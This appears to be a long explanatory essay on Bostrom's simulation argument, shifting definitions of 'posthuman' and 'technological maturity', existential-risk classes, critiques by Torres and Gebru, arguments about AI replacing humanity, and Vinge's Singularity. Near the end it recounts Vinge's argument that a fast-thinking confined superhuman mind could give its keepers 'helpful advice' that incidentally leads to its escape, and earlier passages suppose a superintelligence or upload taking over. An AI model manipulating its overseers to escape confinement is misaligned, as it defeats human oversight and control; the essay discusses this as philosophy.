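Bostrom wrote N as the share of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations and have the means, multiplied by the average number that each of these runs. That average could be huge, because even at his highest estimate of the computing needed, one planet-sized computer could simulate all of human history a million times in one second. If each interested civilisation ran only a million simulations, keeping the simulated fraction below 1 per cent would require fewer than about one civilisation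 in a hundred million to be both posthuman and interested.

That leaves three alternatives, and Bostrom concluded that at least one of them must be true:

- almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage;
- almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations;
- almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

Bostrom argued that if almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, and we cannot tell whether we are, we should think we almost certainly are. People sometimes object that we might be the original civilisation, which has yet to run its simulations. He replied that this is possible, but if everyone in our position guessed the same, nearly all of them would be wrong.

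Bostrom described the first alternative as humanity going extinct before the posthuman stage. The formula is broader, because f depends only on whether a civilisation reaches that stage. He pointed out that technological civilisation might collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely, in which case humanity would survive but never run a simulation.

Bostrom did not argue that we are simulated. In the draft he recommended spreading belief roughly evenly over the three alternatives. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites a 2005 paper of his for a probability of around 20 per cent that we live in a simulation. By 2025 he preferred not to give a number and spoke only of a "substantial probability".

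One objection concerns the word "currently". We learn which technologies are possible by studying the world around us, and if that world is simulated, its physics may be nothing like the physics of the computer running it. Bostrom answered that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about technology is sound and the argument still holds. This works because he was only trying to establish that one of the three alternatives is true.

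### A mistake in the formula

Cancelling H is valid only if civilisations that run simulations had, on average, about as many people before the posthuman stage as civilisations in general. Bostrom overlooked this, and he and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki corrected the mistake eight years later.

If there were only two civilisations, one might have a trillion people and die out, while the other might have ten billion people before it became posthuman and then run ten simulations of its history. Here f is one half and N is 10, so the formula gives 5/6, or 83 per cent. But only 100 billion of the 1,110 billion people would be simulated, which is 9 per cent.

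One of Bostrom and Kulczycki's repairs assumes that the difference in population is not astronomically large. For example, they showed that the conclusion survives if civilisations that don't run many simulations have, on average, no more than a million times as many early people as those that do. If the simulating civilisations had 100 billion early people each, the others would need an average of more than 100 million billion to exceed that limit. With 20 billion alive at any time, that would take about 100 million years. They thought this was ample time for a species like ours either to die out or to develop posthuman technology.

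Their other repair counts only people whose position in history is like ours. They suggested ranking everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. A history can contain at most one person ranked exactly one billion, so a civilisation does not add more people in that position by taking a very long time to reach the posthuman stage.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* was followed by *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, which reports serious errors in both versions of the argument, found during an attempt to put them into predicate logic. It offers corrected proofs but concludes that the results are much less impressive than they first appeared, partly because vague words about size had misled readers. The original does depend heavily on "extremely small" and "significant number", and on "most" in its definition of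 the posthuman stage.

### The posthuman condition

In *The Future of Humanity*, which he circulated in draft in 2007, Bostrom used "posthuman" differently again. He sorted possible long-term futures into four families: extinction, a cycle of collapse and recovery, a plateau at or somewhat above the present level, and "posthumanity". To separate a plateau from posthumanity he needed to say when life had changed enough to count as a new condition. He gave a list, and a society is in a posthuman condition if at least one item on it is true:

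- the population is greater than a trillion;
- life expectancy is greater than 500 years;
- a large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum;
- most people have near-complete control over what their senses take in, most of the time;
- psychological suffering has become rare;
- some other change has occurred that is as large or as profound as one of these.

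Bostrom admitted that the list was vague and arbitrary, but excused this because the rest of the paper was at least as schematic. He also said that the list, unlike some other accounts of posthumanity, doesn't require anyone to modify human nature directly; a trillion people exactly like us would be enough.

Most of the items describe how people live, whereas the 2003 definition describes what a civilisation is able to do. A society that could stop ageing but chose not to would come no closer to meeting any item on the list, because its life expectancy would stay the same. Societies could also cross the thresholds in quite different ways. According to Bostrom, someone who kept the death rate of a twenty-year-old for life could expect to live about a thousand years, so a cure for ageing might be sufficient by itself. Uploading would almost certainly be sufficient too. Uploads don't age, they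 could live in virtual worlds of their own choosing, and they could copy themselves in minutes or hours, so with enough hardware their number could quickly pass a trillion.

The open-ended last item is hard to apply. Bostrom put the population at about 5 million when agriculture began and at 6.6 billion when he was writing, a rise of more than a thousandfold. The threshold of a trillion people is only about 150 times the later figure. If growth of that size is profound enough to end the human condition, one might wonder why the much larger growth of the past ten thousand years didn't. Bostrom did say that agriculture and language may have changed the human condition significantly, but his diagrams show everything since then within a single human band. Perhaps the thresholds are best read as signs that a society has become very unlike ours, without implying that equal ratios mean equal change.

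A posthuman condition need not be a good one. Bostrom considered whether humanity might deliberately stop technological development permanently. The halt would have to hold everywhere for tens of thousands of years, and he doubted that people could manage this without something like worldwide surveillance or mind-control technology. Such tyrannical measures might change life so fundamentally that the result would itself count as posthuman, even if people had adopted them to remain human.

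Bostrom allowed that a posthuman civilisation might later return to a human condition, although he suggested that the yearly chance of such a return might fall over time.

### Technological maturity

Bostrom later settled on the term "technological maturity" for a stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. He had already called the posthuman stage a "mature stage of technological development" in the 2001 draft.

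Bostrom has gradually, but not completely, replaced "posthuman" with "technological maturity". In *Existential Risks* (2002), he wrote about the transition from a human to a "posthuman" society. In *The Simulation Argument* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, he restated the three alternatives using "technological maturity" and "technologically mature civilizations" in place of "posthuman". Yet two years later he and Kulczycki went back to "posthuman stage" in their main text and wrote of a "technologically mature civilization" in a note. In 2013 he used technological maturity in his definition of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which is set at technological maturity, he asks what people would live for if machines could do everything better. In the 2025 FAQ, the three alternatives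 still contain the word "posthuman", but the answers that follow mostly refer to technological maturity.

Bostrom could swap "posthuman" and "technologically mature" in the simulation argument without weakening it, but the terms are not equivalent. Whether a civilisation is posthuman under the 2003 definition depends on what we can show to be possible, while technological maturity depends on what is actually achievable. If undiscovered physics permits computers vastly better than any we can now describe, a civilisation with all the machines in Drexler's books might be posthuman in the 2003 sense and still be far from technological maturity.

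A civilisation could also be as advanced as any civilisation can get and never reach the posthuman stage as Bostrom defined it in 2003, if many of the technologies that now look possible are too hard to develop. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture": if scientific and technological efforts never effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where one pours determines which part fills first, but with enough sand the whole box fills. He also explained that the conjecture could fail if some technology were consistent with the laws of physics but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it.

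Maturity seems the better concept for long-term forecasting because it doesn't depend on when the forecaster is writing. But it is harder to recognise, because a civilisation would have trouble knowing that nothing much better remained to be found, whereas it could compare its machines with a list drawn up in 2003.

### Three imagined societies

Three hypothetical societies make the differences easier to see. The first has technology close to the limits of what is possible, but its people are unenhanced. They live about eighty years, suffer about as much as we do, and number fewer than a trillion. In the second, people have altered their biology and live for 600 years, but their computers and factories are only modestly better than ours. The third has just over a trillion ordinary humans, spread across a great many space habitats, and its technology is also far from the limits.

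| Society | Posthuman stage (2003) | Posthuman condition (2009) | Technological maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced people, near-maximal technology | Yes | Unclear: only under the last item on the list | Yes |
| Enhanced people living 600 years, technology far from the limits | No | Yes, by life expectancy | No |
| Just over a trillion ordinary humans, technology far from the limits | No | Yes, by population | No |

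It is unclear whether the unenhanced society counts as posthuman, because its people fail all the specific tests on Bostrom's list. One could argue that merely having such technology is as profound a change as living for 500 years, especially if machines do all the work. But Bostrom wrote that he was interested in a level of development that would involve "a radical change in the human condition", and it is odd to say this of people who have chosen to live much as we do.

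None of the three definitions determines whether a society contains posthuman beings. If the 600-year-olds stay healthy and active for most of their lives, they are posthuman by Bostrom's 2008 test, because nobody today can stay healthy for nearly that long. The other two societies have no posthuman members. So a civilisation needs no posthuman members to be at the posthuman stage, and it can be far short of that stage even if all its members are posthuman.

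### Is "posthuman" the wrong word?

This suggests that Bostrom chose the wrong word in 2003. His own usage in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which appeared the same year, supports the complaint. There, being posthuman requires radical changes to brains and bodies, so ordinary people who own a planet-sized computer are not posthuman.

The word fits even less well when the simulation argument is applied to other species. The fraction f covers all civilisations at about our level, including any that began on other planets, whose members were never human. *Simulation Argument errors*, a post in an online discussion, argues that Bostrom switched between two meanings, "descended from humans" and "very technologically advanced". In the abstract he wrote about the future of the human species, while in the central calculation he counted civilisations in general. In the post's example, 90 per cent of civilisations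 reach the posthuman stage and 90 per cent of those want to run ancestor-simulations, but humanity is among the failures. There could then be many simulated aliens but no simulated humans.

Bostrom partly answered this by treating humanity's chance of reaching the posthuman stage as equal to the fraction of civilisations in general that reach it, unless we have evidence that ours is unusual. He thought we have none. This doesn't guarantee that other civilisations would have people with experiences like ours, and the post's author narrowed the objection to this point in the comments. If the other civilisations were swarms of unconscious creatures, their simulated ancestors would be no evidence about whether we are simulated. The objection would stand even if Bostrom had written "technologically mature" instead of "posthuman" throughout, so the choice of word is not the only problem.

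The problem with the word is clearer in Bostrom's discussion of whether posthumans would want to run ancestor-simulations. He suggested that such simulations might have no scientific value for a posthuman civilisation, given its "unfathomably superior intellectual sophistication". He added that posthumans might regard many of our desires as silly, or might get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain directly. These suggestions are about posthuman beings, but he defined a posthuman civilisation only by its technology. The unenhanced people in the imagined society above have that technology, but they have no superior intellect and share our desires.

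Other readers have since supplied their own definitions. White (2016), in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization*, takes a "post-human" civilisation to be one more advanced than ours that can simulate a state of affairs like ours, which is faithful to the argument. But he also writes about securing a "post-human future" and maintaining a "post-human situation". A reader of *The Transhumanist FAQ* would probably take these phrases to be about altered people.

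The best defence of the word "posthuman" is that people with such technology wouldn't stay as they are. Physics almost certainly allows bodies and minds to be redesigned, and *Deep Utopia* describes human nature as "entirely malleable" at technological maturity. Hammerton's (2024) review of the book refers to futuristic technologies that "make us post-human", as though the change obviously followed from the technology. *A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, calls it "a fantasy" that *Homo sapiens* could rule a "solved" universe while keeping its core biology and its savanna desires.

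Bostrom's doubts about a permanent halt to technological development can be adapted to strengthen this defence. A civilisation that could enhance people but never did would have to maintain that restraint everywhere, even among small groups who disagreed, for as long as it lasted. People already want longer life and better health, so some would surely accept enhancement.

This makes it likely that a posthuman stage would sooner or later have posthumans in it. But that is a prediction about what people would do with their technology, and the 2003 definition doesn't require it to come true. A society might restrict enhancement successfully for a long time, or reach the necessary computing power before it could alter minds safely. "Technologically mature" is the better term because it leaves open whether the civilisation has posthumans in it. That question matters to the simulation argument.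 Bostrom observed that many humans would run ancestor-simulations if they could afford to. If people with those desires survive into a technologically mature civilisation, and are rich and free enough to act on them, it is much harder to believe that almost nobody there would run one.

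## Would a posthuman future count as the survival of humanity?

Bostrom first classified the worst things that could happen to humanity by whether anyone would become posthuman. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought much of that potential lay in becoming posthuman. So of two people who hope that humanity survives, one may want people like us to go on living, and the other may want something better to come from us.

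Bostrom took two of the names for his four classes from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- In a *bang*, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus.
- In a *crunch*, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, perhaps because a world government stops technological progress for good.
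- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, a single upload might make itself superintelligent, take over, and prevent anyone else from uploading.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value.

A crunch need not kill anyone. Bostrom's example was *Brave New World*, in which most people are content. He also counted "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves too difficult. A species that lived much as we do for another million years without becoming posthuman would have suffered an existential disaster by this definition.

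Timing could matter too. Bostrom noted that many people alive today would like to become posthuman themselves. If "desirable" means desirable for them, a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died first. He said that whether to interpret "desirable" this way raised a deep problem about value, which he left unresolved.

### What the 2013 version repaired

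Bostrom explained in a note that by "posthumanity" he meant a society of highly enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become". This defines posthumanity by who belongs to it, whereas the definition he had already drafted for the simulation argument relied on technology alone. It also seems to exclude an AI built from scratch, since nobody can become one. Yet in another note he wrote that a superintelligence that held humanity back forever would itself count as "some form of posthumanity" unless it were quite limited.

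A badly programmed superintelligence therefore appears in two of Bostrom's classes. It is a bang if it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills us in the process, and a shriek if it takes over and pursues the wrong goals. But the device would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth, so by his wording the first case isn't clearly a bang.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) redefined the classes of existential risk around technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's capabilities are close to the feasible maximum. *Human extinction* means dying out before that stage. *Permanent stagnation* means surviving without ever reaching it, whether civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering. In a *flawed realization*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part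 of the possible value and cannot later be put right. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

This solved several problems. A species that dwindled away over centuries fits easily into the new scheme, but it fitted badly into the old one because a bang had to be fairly sudden. Bostrom also no longer had to decide whether a civilisation of machines is posthuman, because he counted it as technologically mature if it could quickly develop the relevant technologies.

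The change matters most for people who could enhance themselves but never do. If they gave up the possibility for good, their future would arguably count as a crunch under the 2002 scheme, however well they lived. Under the 2013 scheme they haven't stagnated, because they have the capabilities. One could still call their future a flawed realization, but that requires a judgement about value, as Bostrom acknowledged. The first two of his new classes are purely descriptive, while the other two depend on what is worth having.

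The word "humanity" is a difficulty for the new scheme, however. Bostrom defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He saw no reason to think that what we have reason to value coincides with our biological species. It need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and permanently preventing any such change might itself be a catastrophe.

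He did not apply this definition consistently. He discussed the possibility that a new intelligent species would evolve on Earth after ours had died out, and he still counted our extinction as an existential catastrophe. But the new species would also be Earth-originating intelligent life, so by the definition humanity would have disappeared for a few million years and then returned.

### Who would be left?

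"Posthuman future" covers at least three possibilities. Humans and posthumans might live side by side, humans might gradually turn into posthumans until nobody like us remained, or AI might replace us without any human becoming posthuman. The FAQ's definition of a posthuman includes wholly synthetic intelligences, so it allows the third possibility, but transhumanists generally want people who decline enhancement to be free to stay as they are.

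The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now a fierce critic of the movement, has tried to separate these cases by distinguishing kinds of extinction. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023), an article for Salon, describes three. *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. *Final extinction* happens if it also leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* happens if it has successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

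The table applies these terms, and Bostrom's 2013 classes, to five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Normative extinction | Bostrom's 2013 class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and posthumans live side by side | No | No | No | None, if things go well |
| All humans gradually become a posthuman species | Yes | No | Depends on what the posthumans are like | None, if things go well |
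| Conscious AI replaces humans | Yes | No | Depends on what else successors ought to have | None, if the AI realises enough value |
| Unconscious AI replaces humans and reaches technological maturity | Yes | No | Yes, if successors ought to be conscious | Flawed realization |
| A pandemic kills everyone and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | No | Human extinction |

Torres has not always used the words this way. Someone who is apparently Torres, commenting under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, uses "terminal extinction" for a disappearance without successors ("final extinction" in the Salon article) and "phyletic extinction" for the case in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species.

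The distinctions are useful because people can agree in words and disagree about nearly everything else. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, observes that philosophers writing about extinction use "humanity" in many senses, with no clear agreement on what it means. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that if a superintelligence killed every person on Earth and took our place, "human extinction" in Bostrom's sense would not have occurred, because intelligent life from Earth would still exist.

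The longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a narrower definition, which Torres also discusses. They count as human any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. A machine with a rich inner life might qualify if it counted as a descendant, but one that felt nothing and cared only about making paperclips presumably would not.

This doesn't imply that Bostrom, Greaves or MacAskill would be indifferent to the killing of eight billion people. Torres grants that someone who accepts the broad definition could still call it a horrible catastrophe. But signing a statement against "human extinction" doesn't show whether a person objects to the disappearance of our species.

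### Is the posthuman ideal "pro-extinctionist"?

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, writes that the goal of creating posthumans "could be seen as a form of 'pro-extinctionism'", partly because Torres predicts that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world ruled by posthumans. Torres also thinks that many transhumanists would not much mind this outcome.

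The prediction may be right, but it isn't enough to make someone a pro-extinctionist. In the article on superintelligence, Torres defines pro-extinctionists as people who think it would be better for us not to exist than to continue existing. A transhumanist who wants enhanced and unenhanced people to live together does not think that. The label fits writers who say our species should die out, and Torres is right that some do.

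There is also a tension with Torres's own ethics. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On a "further-loss" view, the state is bad in addition to the process, because it prevents all the good people might have enjoyed or created. On an "equivalence" view, only the process matters, so the end of our species would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered or died early as a result.

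Torres accepts the equivalence view "with some qualifications". But on that view, a wholly voluntary change into posthumans, over many generations and without suffering, seems no worse than universal childlessness. Torres could object that the real transition would be neither voluntary nor painless. That is a serious objection to how posthumans would arrive, but not to a world that has posthumans and no *Homo sapiens*.

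### Eugenics and choice

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a broader attack in the journal *First Monday*. They grouped seven movements or ideas under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Modern cosmism is close to Extropianism. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

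Gebru and Torres's paper traces much of the push to build artificial general intelligence to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. Jaiswal (2025) explains the argument in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first eugenicists wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. A second wave arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave. They argue that the old prejudices have survived in it, citing offensive statements by leading figures, support for the work of Charles Murray, and a preoccupation with IQ.

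Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. But a sound idea can have bad origins, and the Extropians of the 1980s were not simply carrying out Huxley's programme. *Against TESCREALISM*, a Substack post, objects that a critic can discredit anything by grouping it arbitrarily with bad things. This is a fair reply to guilt by association, but it doesn't answer the charge of present prejudice, which depends on what people in these communities now say and do.

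In the Asterisk article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym picks out some shared assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, yet both assume that intelligent beings descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of the seven views holds them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

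Other defenders of futurism share some of the critics' politics. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to the critics in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They returned to the subject in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode whose topics include the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives to it.

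Transhumanists usually answer the charge of eugenics by saying that enhancement should be an individual choice. In the FAQ, Bostrom condemned the old movement's forced sterilisations and its assumptions about race and class, and wanted to leave decisions about reproduction to parents. This is an important difference, since compulsion made eugenics so terrible for many of its victims. But the early eugenicists also encouraged people they approved of to have more children, which need not involve force. Rejecting compulsion doesn't by itself remove the idea that some kinds of people are better than others. Leaving the decision to parents also means that a child whose genes they alter has no say in it.

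Competition may also limit the choice. In an appendix to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom described a future in which uploads and machine intelligences copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything they value that isn't productive, fall behind those that don't. If property rights are almost perfectly secure, the hobbyists' share of total resources merely shrinks. If property rights are less secure, the hobbyists may die out. Bostrom suggested taxing everyone else to keep them competitive, but he thought this would work only under a single highest authority, because any society that didn't subsidize its hobbyists could outcompete those that did.

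Bostrom worried about what posthumans might lose. But someone who keeps an ordinary brain in such a world would, much like a hobbyist, be at a permanent disadvantage because of something they value. The freedom to remain human would then need the same kind of protection, possibly for as long as civilisation lasts, and a promise not to coerce anyone would not provide it.

### Present people and future people

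The other main complaint is that the posthuman ideal slights people who are alive now. Bostrom's arithmetic in the 2013 paper shows why critics worry. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, that is 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected hundred million lives. Including space and digital minds raises Bostrom's estimate of future lives to at least 10^52 of ordinary length, which makes almost any present need look tiny by comparison.

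Brennan replies that longtermists rarely behave as if they believed this. Large effective altruist funders support both charities for people alive now and projects for the future. People who worry about AI mostly think the danger is near and fairly likely, and don't rely on tiny probabilities. Brennan adds that caring about future people is common sense when it comes to climate change, and concludes that the disagreement with Torres is really about facts.

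Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone within thirty years has reason to prevent it without considering future generations, since the victims would include most people alive today. That reason is weaker when the risk is small. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or reduce the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. Two officials could agree on every fact and still choose differently, because one counts the lives of people who may never exist and the other doesn't. Bostrom called his principle of minimising existential risk a rule of thumb rather than an absolute rule, but he thought this objective should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind.

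Torres's alternative would also harm some people alive today. Brennan quotes Torres's call to "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and points out that about half of all children once died before age 15, while 96 per cent now survive. People waiting for treatments that don't exist yet would be among those who lose most from a halt.

### Should AI replace us?

A few writers have openly welcomed the replacement of humans by machines. Torres quotes Moravec as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". The physicist Max Tegmark reported in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Torres cited that phrase in 2025 as evidence that such views are widespread in the technology industry, but one secondhand remark can't show how widespread they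 are.

In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Derek Shiller made what he called a speculative argument that we may have reason to engineer our own extinction and leave the planet to artificial creatures. He reasoned that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if it takes only a fairly small sacrifice from us, and that artificial creatures might have much better lives than humans do. They could also use the resources that we would otherwise need.

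The harm might not be small. Torres argues that the last generations would suffer in ways that the victims of ordinary disasters don't, because they would know that everything they cared about was ending. This argument is most plausible if nothing follows us. Successors who kept our music and continued our science might make the prospect easier to bear, as children do for some people facing their own deaths. But Torres rejects that future as well, and objects in a note that designing artificial descendants would be a kind of "digital eugenics", a phrase borrowed from Tegmark.

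A second doubt is whether a better world for somebody else is reason enough to let humanity die out. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are "partial", meaning that they come from the particular attachments and projects of the people alive near its end. He thinks the impartial reasons will probably come to favour hastening that end. A parent wouldn't exchange a child for a happier one, and someone might feel the same way about humanity. Shiller's argument would do little to persuade such a person, even if all its claims about the happiness of machines were true.

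Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are more cautious than Shiller, who sees the successors as an improvement on us. They hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value as conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve them. They think it would be useful to consider a successor that could inherit that value and pass it on only if something like climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction.

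Torres has since turned to people who hope to join with AI instead of giving way to it. Torres's July 2026 article in *The Nation*, "The 'Merge' With AI Has Already Begun", warns in its summary that many of us are becoming used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

Anyone who favours replacement also has to know whether the machines would be conscious. Bostrom imagined a future that was very wealthy and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited", because machines without experience had replaced biological minds. Such machines might compose music, run laboratories and describe their feelings at length. If people wrongly took them to be conscious and let them replace humanity, no conscious being would be left to notice the mistake.

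## What did Vernor Vinge mean by the Singularity?

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would be able to create beings more intelligent than humans, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the symposium.

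Vinge had been using the word for about ten years. In a 2001 interview, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its entry for "Singularity". Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first in print on the subject. In the *Omni* piece, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that what followed would be as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole.

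The *Omni* piece was partly about a problem for science fiction writers like Vinge. He thought that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war before then, or progress would make the world unintelligible. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids this problem differently. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, its characters are in suspended animation during the crucial period, so they miss whatever happened.

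### Four routes to a greater mind

In 1993 Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce a mind greater than a human one:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

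Vinge thought that linking people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably be much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he gave up that hope while writing the essay. He reasoned that humans have been shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder.

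Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. That argument works only if the routes can fail separately, but by his own account the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. In notes he added in 2003, included in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he wrote that the biological route also depended on it, though indirectly. A lasting halt in hardware progress could therefore have blocked all four.

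His dates came from the same hardware trend. His friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. So Vinge gave fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. The range doesn't cover anything that such an intelligence might go on to do. He still thought the range reasonable in 2003, and Vinge (2010) repeated it in notes for a talk. By then he had dropped biology from his main list of routes to such intelligence and added "Digital Gaia", a vast number of small networked processors and sensors embedded in people and in everything they make.

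He also considered how he might be wrong. Brains might be far more powerful than most researchers believed, in which case hardware would level off before matching them. Later he worried more about software. His half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" was that software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware's effectiveness. If so, a millionfold improvement in hardware would yield only twice the gain of a thousandfold one, and doubling the gain again would take a trillionfold improvement. Vinge admitted that he could not measure software's effectiveness, so this is only an illustration.

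A world like that might have splendid entertainment and enormous databases, but Vinge did not think it would have a Singularity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody would ever properly absorb. He objected to the remark that Ulam attributed to von Neumann because von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking only of ordinary progress.

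### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind running faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind that he found hard to describe precisely. Bostrom's weak and strong superintelligence follow the same division. Vinge's essay already contained the example of a dog whose mind is sped up but never acquires human insight.

He introduced weak superhumanity to argue against Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each minute for the masters would give the prisoner almost two years to think. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that would incidentally lead to escape. The example doesn't require the prisoner to be wiser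 than a human.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* ends with a discussion of strong superhumanity. Vinge expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He thought our idea of good and evil would not fit these minds, because it assumes isolated, unchanging minds connected by low-bandwidth links.

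A human mind running a million times faster could do a great deal of research, but its wishes might remain ordinary, and it could explain itself to a patient listener. A strongly superhuman mind might be impossible for people to understand even if it worked slowly. Vinge said the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. But in 1998 he also accepted that simple uploads would be superhuman from an outsider's point of view, although they would not become much greater within themselves. He never made it clear whether a world of very fast but otherwise ordinary minds would have passed through the Singularity.

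### Greater minds, faster progress and failed predictions

In the essay's central passage, Vinge starts from the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He argues that progress will be much faster once such an intelligence drives it, because that progress may include making still more intelligent beings in even less time. He says that, from the human point of view, this will throw away all the old rules, perhaps "in the blink of an eye". He calls "this event" a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

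By this stage it isn't clear whether "this event" is the arrival of the greater minds, the runaway progress, or the failure of our models. Vinge writes that superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity, but later says that its essence is "the intellectual runaway". He took the idea of a runaway from the statistician I. J. Good, and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

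Vinge supported the claim about speed with an analogy. Natural selection tests a design by building it and seeing whether it survives, so the world acts as its own simulator. Humans can run "what if?" simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations even faster would bring about a change as great as the one that separated humans from other animals.

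This makes faster progress plausible in fields where simulation is enough, but less plausible where researchers have to wait for real-world results. A superhuman biologist with a new drug against ageing might still need years to find out whether it lengthened people's lives.

Fast progress can be predictable. Vinge based his own forecast on the improvement of computer hardware, which had been extremely rapid and, in his words, "amazingly steady". His argument for unpredictability also needed greater-than-human minds. If progress comes from beings whose reasons we can't follow, we may be unable to see where it is going, whatever its speed.

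### The Post-Human era and the posthuman stage

Vinge wrote that we would be in the "Post-Human era" a month or two after the Singularity, or perhaps a day or two. He gave no formal definition and said he could offer only analogies. His main one was the rise of humankind among the animals. He thought a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The era therefore begins when humans are no longer in charge. Humans could survive into it, although Vinge considered extinction possible.

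This differs from Bostrom's posthuman stage. Vinge used "Post-Human" to name a period, a use Bostrom later ruled out in the FAQ. Bostrom's stage depends on which technologies a civilisation has, not on who runs it, and it could be hundreds of thousands of years away.

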